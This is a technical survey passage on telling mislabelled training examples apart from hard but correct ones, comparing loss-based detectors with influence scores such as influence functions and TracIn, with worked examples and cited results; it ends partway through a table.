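| | Nearby labels agree | Nearby labels are split between two classes |
|---|---|---|
| **Many examples nearby** | A different label is wrong | Neither label is an error |
| **Few examples nearby** | The shared label may be the true class, or the sample may be too small to tell | The inputs may lie near a boundary, or the classes may really mix there |

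When an example has many similar examples around it, the training set contains enough information to judge its label. A single "dog" label among a thousand near-identical cats is an error, while an even split between two diseases across many similar cases reflects real ambiguity. When there are only a few similar examples, the labels can have more than one explanation. If two of three similar photographs are labelled "cat" and the third "lynx", one label could be wrong, or the photographs could show two species that look alike. No score computed from the training set alone, including an influence score, can determine which explanation is correct.

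Outside information can help tell hard examples from wrong ones. For instance, a person who looks at the photographs may recognise the lynx. George and colleagues also describe a partial remedy, data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training inputs. The copies should make a rare example look more trustworthy and leave an ambiguous one as suspect as before. But they keep the original's label, so they would presumably also make a mislabelled rare image look more trustworthy.

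### A controlled test of hardness and noise

Real datasets have no record of which examples are hard, so it is difficult to check whether a detector spares them. Forouzesh and Thiran (2023), in *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, solved this by building the hardness in. They took TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and gave each class a hardness level from 0 to 4 and a noise level from 0 to 4. Each of the 25 combinations covered eight classes. They did this three times, making examples hard in a different way each time:

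- **Imbalance.** Each step up in hardness halved the number of images in a class. The size of the resulting dataset, about 31,000 images, implies 400 images in each of the easiest classes and 25 in each of the hardest.
- **Diversification.** Every class had the same number of images, but the easier classes had fewer distinct ones. The hardest classes kept 400 different photographs, while the easiest had 25 photographs and 15 altered versions of each.
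- **Closeness to the boundary.** A network with 90.88% test accuracy stood in for the true boundary between classes. Forouzesh and Thiran shifted each image's pixels slightly in the direction that raised this network's loss, with larger shifts at higher levels. They discarded any image that the network then assigned to another class.

They then added label noise. At noise level $n$, they replaced each label at random with probability $0.4 \times n/4$, so the replacement rate rose from 0% to 40% in steps of ten points. Overall, about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

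In all three datasets, the loss at the end of training rose and the network's confidence in its prediction fell as the hardness level increased. This effect was weakest near the boundary, where the pixel shifts had to stay small. Raising the noise level moved both measures in the same directions, so they can confuse hard examples with mislabelled ones. Summed loss and the area under the margin had the same problem, since each responded to noise in the same way as to at least one kind of hardness.

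One measure behaved differently. Forouzesh and Thiran stopped at the first epoch where training accuracy reached 50% and took each image's feature vector, $h(x_i)$, from the layer before the network's output. They averaged these vectors over all images with the same recorded label to get a centroid, $o_{\tilde y_i}$, and computed the distance

$$d_i = \lVert h(x_i) - o_{\tilde y_i} \rVert_2.$$

This distance grew with noise but not with hardness. Their explanation is that images from a hard class still resemble one another, so training draws their features together. A mislabelled image usually has little in common with the class it is labelled as. The difference was greatest in the middle of training.

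Their detector combines this distance with the share of epochs in which the network predicts the recorded label, which separates easy examples from the rest. It fits a mixture with three components, one each for easy, hard and wrong examples, because a two-component mixture tended to group hard and wrong examples together. The table compares it with three detectors based on loss. "Hard examples kept" refers to correctly labelled images at the highest hardness level. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on the images each detector kept.

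| Dataset | Detector | Wrong labels removed | Hard examples kept | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Final loss, cut at the median | 69% | 3% | 25.8% |
| | Final loss, mixture | 10% | 57% | 31.1% |
| | Summed loss, mixture | 52% | 12% | 30.3% |
| | Distance and accuracy, mixture | 46% | 61% | 34.9% |
| Diversification | Final loss, cut at the median | 73% | 38% | 42.7% |
| | Final loss, mixture | 34% | 66% | 42.9% |
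| | Summed loss, mixture | 63% | 69% | 45.6% |
| | Distance and accuracy, mixture | 43% | 68% | 45.4% |
| Boundary | Final loss, cut at the median | 82% | 46% | 43.3% |
| | Final loss, mixture | 22% | 79% | 44.9% |
| | Summed loss, mixture | 97% | 70% | 50.7% |
| | Distance and accuracy, mixture | 68% | 77% | 49.8% |

Loss does badly on the imbalanced dataset. The dataset's 40 hardest classes had roughly 800 correctly labelled images between them, and the median cut kept about 24, fewer than one per class. This is partly because the cut-off discards half the data when only a fifth of the labels are wrong. Comparing the summed-loss detector with the distance-based one is fairer, because they kept almost the same number of images (25,600 and 25,700). The summed-loss detector removed slightly more wrong labels but kept only 12% of the hard examples, while the distance-based one kept 61%. Keeping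 the rare classes also mattered more for accuracy than removing errors. The final-loss mixture found only a tenth of the wrong labels, yet the network trained on its selection did slightly better than the one trained on the summed-loss selection.

Summed loss did well on the other two datasets. Under diversification, it removed many more wrong labels than the distance-based detector and kept about as many hard examples. With hard examples near the boundary, it removed nearly all the wrong labels. It gave the best test accuracy on both, by less than a percentage point. Forouzesh and Thiran prefer their own detector because real datasets mix all kinds of hardness, and it was the only one that did reasonably well everywhere. That is a fair argument, but their results don't support the general claim that loss can't tell hard examples from wrong ones. They show that loss measured once, late in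 training, separates the two poorly, and that summed loss fails mainly when some classes are much smaller than others. The comparison did not include the obvious remedy for unequal class sizes, which is to rank examples within each class.

The exact figures are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper reports that the distance-based detector removed 58% of wrong labels and kept 47% of hard examples on the imbalanced data, instead of 46% and 61%. Whole classes were also either hard or easy, so the study did not test an isolated odd photograph in an otherwise easy class.

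Forouzesh and Thiran also filtered two datasets with human labelling errors. On a version of Wei and colleagues' relabelled CIFAR-10 with about 9% of labels wrong, training on the examples their method selected gave 89.9% test accuracy, compared with 86.2% for the summed-loss mixture. The mixture discarded 30% of the data and their method only 10%, so the difference may be due as much to the cut-off as to the ranking. On Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs, the two accuracies differed by only 0.3 percentage points.

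### Giving high-loss examples a trial

A detector can also look at how an example responds to training. Xia and colleagues point out that an example may have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it belongs to an underrepresented group and the network has hardly trained on it. Methods that train only on low-loss examples make this worse. They leave the rare example out, so its loss stays high and they leave it out again.

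Xia and colleagues break the cycle by ranking examples on the lower end of a confidence interval for the mean loss. One version of their score has the form

$$\ell^{*} = \tilde\mu - c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4t)}{n_t}},$$

where $\tilde\mu$ is the mean of the last $t$ losses after removing outliers, $n_t$ is the number of times the method has selected the example for training, and $c$ collects the remaining terms. Take $t = 10$ and $c = 0.2$. An example with a mean loss of 1.0 that the method has selected ten times scores 0.88. One with a mean loss of 1.2 that it has selected only once scores 0.82, so it now ranks as more trustworthy and gets another turn. If its label is correct, training on it should lower its loss, and it can then stay in the selection on its own merits. A wrong label's loss should fall less, because similar examples pull the network the other way.

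The trial is risky because a network can also lower the loss on a wrong label by memorising it. Xia and colleagues therefore start with a small correction. They tested their method on a version of MNIST with the digits 0 to 4 cut to 1% of their usual number, so that these digits made up about 1% of the training set. With 10% class-dependent noise, the rare digits made up 0.09% of the examples that Co-teaching selected and 0.60% of those that their method selected. Test accuracy was nearly 30 points higher than with the competing methods. But the rare digits were still underrepresented, and on the web-scraped Clothing1M the gain over the best competitor was only 1.3 points.

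Other methods follow the network's predictions instead of giving examples extra turns. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) addresses the trade-off in any loss cut-off, which loses hard examples if set low and admits wrong labels if set high. It subtracts each other class's probability from that of the recorded label and tests whether the gap tends to grow during training. The test compares every pair of epochs and counts how often the later gap is higher. If the gap goes from −0.6 to −0.4, −0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, it rises in nine of the ten pairs. The network preferred another class for four of the five epochs, but the upward trend suggests that the label is correct.

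*Late Stopping* (2023) ranks examples by how long the network takes to predict the recorded label for several epochs in a row. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this picked out both correct and wrong labels better than loss did. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares two images of moles, one labelled correctly and the other mislabelled "melanoma". Because the correctly labelled image is hard to learn, the two can't be told apart by entropy alone, which measures how evenly the network spreads its predicted probability over the classes. The paper therefore also checks whether the predictions match the labels. They usually match throughout training for easy examples, persistently differ for mislabelled ones, and match only some of the time for hard ones.

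All these methods depend on the network eventually learning the hard examples from patterns they share with others. A one-off image that the network can only memorise will look much like an error. Very small classes can cause the same failure. On Forouzesh and Thiran's imbalanced dataset, a median cut on the share of epochs in which the prediction matched the label kept only 0.3% of the hard examples, fewer than a median cut on final loss.

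### Wrong labels with low loss

A wrong label can have a low loss simply because the network has already memorised it, which measuring the loss earlier or averaging it over training can correct. Systematic errors are more serious. Suppose the "pleasant" rule described earlier marks 1,000 film reviews as positive when 50 of them are negative. A model that relies on the word predicts all 1,000 labels, including the 50 wrong ones. The loss on those 50 falls as early and as far as on the 950 correct labels, so no choice of epoch will expose them.

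Similar errors occur in photographs. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples*, give the example of an aeroplane over the sea labelled "ship". The background supports the wrong label, and the network learns that label early. In an experiment with 20% instance-dependent noise on CIFAR-10, 53.8% of the mislabelled images that the network learned early were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of the true one, compared with 5.4% of the other mislabelled images. Forouzesh and Thiran's distance would probably miss many of these errors too, since the images lie close to the centroid of the labelled class. Their controlled test replaced labels at random, so it was unlikely to reveal this.

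Loss tends to miss the wrong labels that a network learns early, and these are also the most harmful. Yuan and colleagues took CIFAR-10 with 20,000 wrong labels and 30,000 correct ones, and recorded when a network first predicted each wrong label in two consecutive epochs. They divided the wrong labels into five groups of 4,000 by that time, and trained new networks on the correct examples plus one group. The noise rate was about 12% each time, but the group learned earliest lowered test accuracy the most. A training set selected for low loss can therefore have few wrong labels but still include the most harmful ones.

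The type of noise also changes which signal works best. Yuan and colleagues took a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise and selected 60% of the examples, either by low loss or by how early the network learned each label. Under uniform noise, 10.4% of the labels selected by loss were wrong, compared with 4.6% of those selected by learning time. Under instance-dependent noise, the figures were 11.1% and 12.5%, so learning time was no longer better. Seedat and colleagues found that researchers had mostly tested hardness scores on uniform noise, which would not reveal a reversal like this.

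Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to check the loss again at the epoch where the network begins to overfit. Among the labels learned early, they remove those with a high loss at that point if the network is confident in another class and small changes to the image barely affect the loss. Under instance-dependent noise, this removed 300 more examples, 91% of them wrong, and raised test accuracy from 83.1% to 84.3%. Some wrong labels evidently have a low loss for only part of training. However, about 12% of the selected labels were still wrong, so this step missed most of the errors among the labels learned early.

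Errors from the web may shorten or remove the early phase on which loss-based detection depends, when the network learns patterns before it memorises errors. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced up to 80% of the correct training images with images from Google image search that workers had checked and found to be wrongly labelled. With uniform noise, accuracy on clean images peaked and then dropped sharply as the network memorised the errors. With web errors the drop was much smaller, and on photographs of car models it was close to zero. Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn patterns first on this kind of data.

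That evidence is indirect. Jiang and colleagues also found web errors less harmful overall than uniform noise, perhaps because the wrong images resemble the right ones, so memorising them late in training would lower accuracy only slightly. But web errors were harder to overcome. Their training method, which favours low-loss examples, improved the best accuracy by 16.3% at 50% uniform noise and by only 2.4% at 50% web noise.

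### How the error rate changes the list

A detector's list of suspects can be mostly right or mostly wrong depending on how many labels in the dataset are wrong, even if it flags the same fraction of hard examples and the same fraction of wrong ones on every dataset. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples, 1,000 of them hard, and a loss threshold flags 80% of wrong labels, 15% of hard examples and 0.5% of easy ones.

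| Labels that are wrong | Wrong labels flagged | Hard examples flagged | Easy examples flagged | Share of flags that are wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 150 | 40 | 81% |
| 200 (2%) | 160 | 150 | 44 | 45% |
| 50 (0.5%) | 40 | 150 | 45 | 17% |

The number of false alarms stays between 190 and 195, while the number of errors found falls from 800 to 40. A reviewer checks about 1.2 flagged examples for each error found at the highest rate and about six at the lowest. Recall is 80% in every row, and the AUROC would barely change.

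A test with 10% planted noise corresponds to the top row, where four in five flags are correct. On data about as clean as CIFAR-10's test set, the share of correct flags should be closer to the 17% in the bottom row. Reviewing the flagged examples would still be worthwhile, since it would find 40 errors, while checking the same number of randomly chosen examples would find about one. Automatic deletion would be harder to justify, because it would remove almost four hard examples for every wrong label. Even if a better detector flagged 5% of hard examples instead of 15%, only 30% of its flags in the bottom row would be correct.

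The calculation assumes that the three rates stay the same when the share of wrong labels changes. This seems reasonable for uniform noise, because Ravikumar and colleagues found almost identical AUROCs for summed loss at 1% and 10% noise. Northcutt and colleagues' study offers a rough check with a different detector. Crowd workers confirmed 15% of that detector's flags on MNIST, the cleanest of the ten datasets, and 75% on QuickDraw, the noisiest. But they confirmed 88% on the newsgroup posts, where only about 1% of labels were wrong, so the number of hard or ambiguous examples matters as well as the error rate.

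*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) tested whether high loss mainly indicates errors in data for aligning language models with human preferences. It reversed the labels of the 40% of examples with the highest loss. This did not repair the drop in performance that those examples caused, and the paper concludes that label errors were not the main reason for the drop. However, reversing all these labels creates more errors than it corrects unless over half of them were wrong, so the result is compatible with a sizeable minority of errors among the high-loss examples.

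### What deletion does to minority groups

In the example above, the threshold flags hard examples 30 times as often as easy ones, so deletion mostly removes examples of people or things that are rare in the data. These examples are also difficult to replace. *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training* removed each kind in turn and found that hard examples contribute more to accuracy on new data, although removing many easy ones also did harm. Yuan and colleagues warn that their own filter could remove valuable examples from minority classes when class sizes are very unequal.

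Ranking within classes protects a small class, but not a small group inside a large class. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) studies a privacy filter that removes examples a network is likely to memorise, and tests it on coloured handwritten digits with a majority and a minority group in each class. The filter removed minority examples more often, and the model's performance on that group suffered more. The paper describes this bias as "in some sense definitional", because minority examples are more prone to memorisation. The filter was not designed to find label errors, but summed loss also tracks memorisation, so using it to delete examples is likely to have a similar bias.

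Leaving the errors in place can hurt minority groups too. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) used methods designed to tolerate label noise to train classifiers on images, with a minority group making up 30% of the data. It measured calibration, meaning how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Calibration for the majority held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but even low error rates affected calibration for the minority. Deleting a minority group's correct examples and leaving wrong labels in the data can both harm the group, which is a reason to have a person check its flagged examples.

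## What does an influence score measure that loss does not?

The loss on a training example comes from a model that has already trained on that example. A wrong label can therefore have a low loss because training on the example moved the model towards that label. Influence scores estimate how much the example changed the model by combining the model's error on the example with how tightly the rest of the data constrains the model, which the loss does not measure. Statisticians worked out this combination for linear regression decades ago, and the modern scores are easiest to understand from that case.

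### Residuals, leverage and deletion

In linear regression the label is a number, such as a house price, and the model predicts it as a weighted sum of features. The residual $e_i = y_i - \hat{y}_i$ is the recorded label minus the prediction. Least squares sets the weights to minimise the sum of squared residuals, so the squared residual is each example's training loss.

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, describe several early statistical methods that looked for bad data by picking the point with the largest residual. That point is the most likely outlier if labels follow a normal distribution and the outlier's mean has shifted. But Cook and Weisberg proved in 1982 that under other assumptions, such as the outlier having a larger variance instead, the most likely outlier may not have the largest residual.

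A single extreme point can pull the whole fit towards itself, which is one reason to distrust residuals. Hammoudeh and Lowd give an example in which the good points follow the line $y = 2x$ and one bad point lies at $x = 5$, $y = 1.2$. A line fitted to all the points predicts every label badly, including those of the good points.

Leverage measures how far a point's features let it do this. If $X$ is the matrix whose rows are the feature vectors, the leverage of point $i$ is

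$$h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i.$$

Raising the label $y_i$ by 1 raises the model's prediction for that point by its leverage, $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features, so a wrong label does not change it. Suppose five houses have 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 rooms and the model is a straight line with an intercept. The ten-room house has a leverage of 0.92, and the four-room house, which has the average number of rooms, has 0.20. The five leverages add up to 2, the number of parameters in the model. In general, leverages add up to the number of parameters, so the average leverage is that number divided by the number of examples.

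Leverage also gives the effect of deleting a point, with no need to refit the model. Let $d_i$ be the deleted residual, meaning the recorded label minus the prediction of a model trained without point $i$. If the point's label had matched that prediction exactly, including the point would have changed nothing. Its real label differs by $d_i$, so including it moves the prediction by $h_i d_i$ towards the label. The remaining gap is $e_i = (1 - h_i)\,d_i$, and therefore

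$$d_i = \frac{e_i}{1-h_i}.$$

A point with a leverage of 0.9 closes nine tenths of the gap between its label and what the other data would predict. Cook's distance, which dates from 1977, uses the same correction to measure how far all the model's predictions move when one point is deleted:

$$D_i = \frac{e_i^2}{m s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of parameters and $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the errors. A point needs both a residual and some leverage to score highly.

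### The influence function

Most models have no exact formula for the effect of deleting a training example. Measuring the effect directly would require training another model for every example in the dataset, and a neural network's results also vary between training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a method from robust statistics to estimate the effect from a single trained model.

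Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$ over $n$ examples. Now give example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum $\hat\theta_\epsilon$, the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Write $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. For a small change, $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)$ is approximately $\nabla R(\hat\theta) + H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The term $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ was already a minimum. To the same accuracy, the gradient on $z$ can stay at its old value. This leaves $H\Delta + \epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0$, and so

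$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

In the influence function, the gradient gives the direction in which a training example pushes the parameters, and the inverse Hessian scales the push. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. If the other examples vary little in some direction, moving the parameters that way raises their loss only slightly, so one example can move the parameters far in that direction.

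Deleting an example amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. By the chain rule, the estimated change in the loss on any example $z'$ is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The score is called cross-influence when $z'$ is a different example from $z$, such as one from a trusted validation set, and self-influence when $z'$ is $z$ itself. Most label-error detectors use self-influence. The factor $1/n$ is the same for every example, so it does not affect the ranking. Signs differ between papers because some measure the effect of adding weight and others the effect of removing it. Under the first convention, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) also follows, a negative value means that extra weight on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. Self-influence is then negative for every example with a nonzero gradient,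 and detectors rank examples by its absolute value.

In linear regression with loss $\tfrac12 e^2$, the gradient is $-e\,x$ and $nH$ is $X^\top X$. Self-influence, with the factor $1/n$ included, becomes

$$e^2\, x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x = e^2 h,$$

the squared residual times the leverage.

Koh and Liang also worked out the logistic case, the standard linear classifier for two classes. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, the model gives the recorded label the probability $p = \sigma(y\theta^\top x)$. Self-influence then has the size

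$$\sigma(-y\theta^\top x)^2 \cdot x^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The first factor is $(1-p)^2$. Since the loss is $\ell = -\ln p$, this factor equals $(1-e^{-\ell})^2$, so it contains the same information as the loss on a different scale. The second factor resembles leverage and depends on the example's own label only through that label's effect on the trained model.

The change of scale matters once the two factors are multiplied. Lowering $p$ from 0.9 to 0.02 raises the loss about 37-fold and the squared error about 96-fold. Lowering it further to 0.0001 more than doubles the loss but raises the squared error by only 4%. Among examples that the model confidently gets wrong, the influence ranking therefore depends almost entirely on the features, while the loss still differs clearly between a probability of 0.02 and one of 0.0001.

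Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and calculated how training images affected its loss on a test image of a 7. To check that both factors matter, they removed each in turn from the calculation. Without the training-error factor, many images that had almost no effect appeared influential. Without the Hessian, every training 7 appeared helpful and every 1 harmful, although many of the harmful images were in fact 7s. They appeared so because pixel values are never negative, so any two images look alike to some degree.

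### Three house prices

Loss and influence scores can rank the same examples differently. Suppose a linear regression predicts house prices in units of £100,000. House A is a mansion unlike any other house in the data, and a clerk has mistyped its price. House B is an ordinary terraced house that sold for far more than its neighbours, and its price is recorded correctly. House C is one of very few farmhouses, and its price is also correct.

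| House | Leverage $h$ | Residual $e$ | First-order self-influence $e^2h$ | Deleted residual $e/(1-h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong, isolated | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.144 | 4.00 |
| B: correct, in a dense region | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 1.00 |
| C: correct, rare | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 1.25 |

Loss ranks the houses B, C, A, which puts A, the only house with a wrong price, last. The model's prediction for A is £40,000 from the recorded price because training on A moved it most of the way there. A model trained without A would miss that price by £400,000. B has the largest loss because hundreds of similar houses largely determine its prediction, and deleting B changes almost nothing.

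Deletion ranks A clearly first, but it also ranks C above B, and the first-order estimate ranks C above everything. C's price is correct, but C scores highly because the data include few other farmhouses from which the model could learn that price. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that some researchers define memorisation as an example's influence on itself, and networks memorise rare correct labels as well as wrong ones. Replacing loss with self-influence therefore removes false alarms for ordinary houses with surprising prices but adds them for unusual houses.

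The first-order estimate is also far too low for A. Deleting A would raise the loss on it by 7.92, which is 55 times the estimate of 0.144. For C the true rise is 0.66, about four times the estimate, and for B it is 0.049, only 8% more. The estimates are too low because the Hessian still includes the deleted example. Most of the curvature in A's direction comes from A itself, so the formula greatly underestimates how far the parameters would move if A were deleted.

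Self-influence approximates the increase in loss on an example after its removal, although Koh and Liang describe it as approximating the error itself. The difference can change the ranking. Adding the first-order increase to the current loss estimates the loss after removal, which is 0.50 for B, 0.28 for C and 0.22 for A, the same order as loss alone.

### When the first-order estimate fails

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that this error can change which example ranks first, even in linear regression. In one illustration, the influence function gives one point the highest score, but deleting a different point, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. They warn that influence estimates can correlate well with the true effects overall and still mislead about extreme examples. Label-error detection mainly involves extreme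 examples.

The size of the error in influence estimates depends on how many parameters the model has per training example. Koh and Liang found that estimated and actual deletion effects matched closely for a logistic classifier on MNIST, which had 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images, so its average leverage was at most about 0.14. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested logistic classifiers with far more parameters per example. One separated dogs from fish using 2,048 features and 1,800 images, and another sorted 4,137 emails into spam and genuine mail using 3,294 features. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data and retrained, they found that influence functions typically underestimated the effect.

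Their correction recomputes the Hessian without the example in question. For a logistic classifier this only requires dividing the influence by $1-h_i$, where the leverage is now

$$h_i = \hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i,$$

with $\hat y_i$ the predicted probability of one of the two classes and $H$ here the sum of the examples' Hessians. In the house-price example, the division raises A's score to 1.44 and C's to 0.375 and leaves B's at 0.047, so the wrong price comes first. The correction adds a negligible amount of computation. Rubinstein and Hopkins also tried it on a wrong label directly. They added an image with an incorrect label to a training set of trucks and automobiles and estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. The corrected estimates came much closer to the truth, and the standard ones were usually too small. Strong regularisation,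 a penalty that keeps the parameters small, made the two agree, because it adds resistance that does not depend on any single example.

The uncorrected score can even fall as an example becomes more influential. Suppose A's deleted residual stays at 4.0 while the house becomes more and more unusual. Since $e = (1-h)d$, the first-order self-influence is

$$e^2h = d^2\,h\,(1-h)^2.$$

The standard estimate rises to 2.37 at a leverage of one third, then drops to 0.144 at 0.9 and 0.0016 at 0.99, because the residual shrinks too fast for the rising leverage to offset. A leverage close to 1 corresponds to a fully memorised label, so the estimate is least sensitive to the errors that a network has memorised most completely.

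Repeated errors cause a different failure, which exact deletion does not avoid. Suppose the clerk entered house A twice, with the same wrong price. The two copies together pull harder, so the residual on each falls from 0.40 to 0.21. Deleting one copy leaves the other in place, and the deleted residual is only 0.40, below those of both correct houses. Hu and colleagues give a formula for this effect, which they call amplification. If $c$ identical copies each have leverage $h$, deleting all of them changes the model by

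$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as deleting one. For the two copies of A, whose leverages are 0.47 each, the ratio is 20. Systematic errors, such as the reviews that the "pleasant" rule mislabels, are similar to one another without being identical, and leave-one-out scores should tend to miss them for the same reason that loss does.

### TracIn

TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, avoids both deletion and the Hessian. It follows the training process and adds up how much the loss on an example $z'$ changed each time the model trained on $z$. If training uses one example at a time, and $w_t$ are the parameters before step $t$, the ideal version is

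$$\text{TracIn}_{\text{ideal}}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \big[\ell(w_t,z') - \ell(w_{t+1},z')\big].$$

Each training step uses one example, so the contributions of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the loss on $z'$.

This accounting shows why a wrong label should have a high self-influence. Suppose the loss on a mislabelled cat photograph falls from 2.3 to 0.1 during training, a net fall of 2.2. If steps on the other photographs raised its loss by a total of 3.0, steps on the photograph itself must have lowered it by 5.2. For an ordinary, correctly labelled cat with the same net fall, steps on the other photographs might account for 2.1 and its own steps for only 0.1. If a correctly labelled photograph were unlike any other, steps on the others would not change its loss, so its own steps would account for the full 2.2. In this idealised case, the wrong label scores more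 than twice as high as the rare correct one. But a wrong label on an equally unusual photograph would also score 2.2, since steps on the others would not raise its loss.

The practical version replaces the change in loss with an approximation. Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ at parameters $w_t$. With step size $\eta_t$, gradient descent changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\,g_t(z)$. For a small step, the resulting fall in the loss on $z'$ is approximately $\eta_t$ times the product of the two gradients, which gives

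$$\text{TracIn}(z,z') = \sum_{t:\,z_t = z} \eta_t\; g_t(z)\cdot g_t(z').$$

When training uses batches of $b$ examples, each example's share is $1/b$ of this. Garima and colleagues compared the approximate and actual changes in loss at each step for a small MNIST network and found a correlation of 0.978.

Replaying every training step would be too slow for a large model, so they evaluate the gradients only at $k$ saved checkpoints, from steps $t_1$ to $t_k$:

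$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_{t_i}(z)\cdot g_{t_i}(z').$$

Setting $z' = z$ turns each product into a squared length:

$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\,\lVert g_{t_i}(z)\rVert^2.$$

In the method of Garima and colleagues, self-influence is a weighted sum of squared gradient norms. At any one checkpoint, it has no term for how much training on the other data hinders fitting the example. This hindrance affects the score only over the course of training, because it keeps the example's gradient large for longer. Garima and colleagues argue that their method also handles duplicates better than measuring influence by deletion, since each copy gets credit for its own training steps even when removing one copy would have no effect.

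### What the last layer adds to the loss

Computing gradients for every parameter of a large network takes a lot of computation, so researchers often compute them only for the last layer. Garima and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, both for TracIn and for the influence functions they compared it with. The last layer's gradient has a simple form, and comparing it with the loss shows exactly what self-influence measures beyond the loss.

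The last layer multiplies a feature vector by a matrix of weights to get one raw score per class, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector, which has nothing to do with leverage, let $p$ be the vector of predicted probabilities, and let $y$ be a vector with 1 for the recorded label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is the matrix $(p-y)\,h(x)^\top$, and its norm is the product of two lengths:

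$$\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert = \lVert p-y\rVert\cdot\lVert h(x)\rVert.$$

With two classes, the recorded label's probability falls short of 1 by $1-p_{\text{label}}$, and the other class has exactly that much. Therefore

$$\lVert p-y\rVert = \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\text{label}}) = \sqrt{2}\,(1-e^{-\ell}).$$

If all feature vectors had the same length, last-layer self-influence at one checkpoint would rise whenever the loss rises, so both would rank the examples identically. Any difference between the two rankings comes from the length of the feature vector, $\lVert h(x)\rVert$.

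With $K$ classes, the length of the error also depends on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the other classes. It is smallest when they share it equally and largest when one of them has it all:

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{K}{K-1}}\,(1-p_{\text{label}}) \;\le\; \lVert p-y\rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_{\text{label}}).$$

With ten classes, the error length is between 1.05 and 1.41 times $1-p_{\text{label}}$, a wide enough range to rank some examples differently from loss. Suppose a network gives every class a probability of 0.1 for one image, and for another gives 0.3 to the recorded label and 0.7 to one other class. The losses are 2.30 and 1.20, but the error lengths are 0.95 and 0.99, so the second image ranks higher by error length. This could help a detector, since strong confidence in a particular other class is better evidence of a wrong label than general uncertainty. But the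 order of two images can't reverse if $1-p_{\text{label}}$ is more than about 1.34 times as large for one as for the other.

Feature length is a crude substitute for leverage because it ignores direction. Suppose a two-feature classifier has a Hessian with a value of 100 along the first feature, where the training data vary a lot, and 1 along the second, where they vary little. An example with features $(10, 0)$ has a squared length of 100, while one with features $(0, 3)$ has a squared length of 9. The corresponding terms in the influence function, $x^\top H^{-1}x$, are 1 and 9. If the errors are equal, the gradient norm ranks the first example as more suspect, but the influence function ranks the second higher because it accounts for how unusual that example is relative to the training data.

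The loss gradient for the whole network is more complicated because each class score has its own gradient with respect to all the parameters. With two classes, the norm of the loss gradient is still $1-p_{\text{label}}$ times a second factor, which now measures how strongly the parameters affect the difference between the two scores. That factor can carry information about the example that the last layer's feature length does not.

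### Fitted labels have no gradient

All these scores contain the error $p-y$, which shrinks to zero as the network fits the label. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the result a "low-loss penalty". They proved that for a model with one output and a standard loss, such as the logistic or squared loss, a lower loss always means a smaller gradient at the output. With several classes, this is usually but not always true. They also trained a network on photographs of frogs and aeroplanes and some handwritten zeros, and found that the ratio of gradient sizes between the photographs and the zeros closely followed their losses throughout training.

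In the earlier five-epoch example, a hard but correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one both ended with a loss of 0.05. The table gives $(1-p_{\text{label}})^2$, the part of TracIn's self-influence that depends on the loss, for each epoch.

| Squared error after epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct label | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 1.47 |
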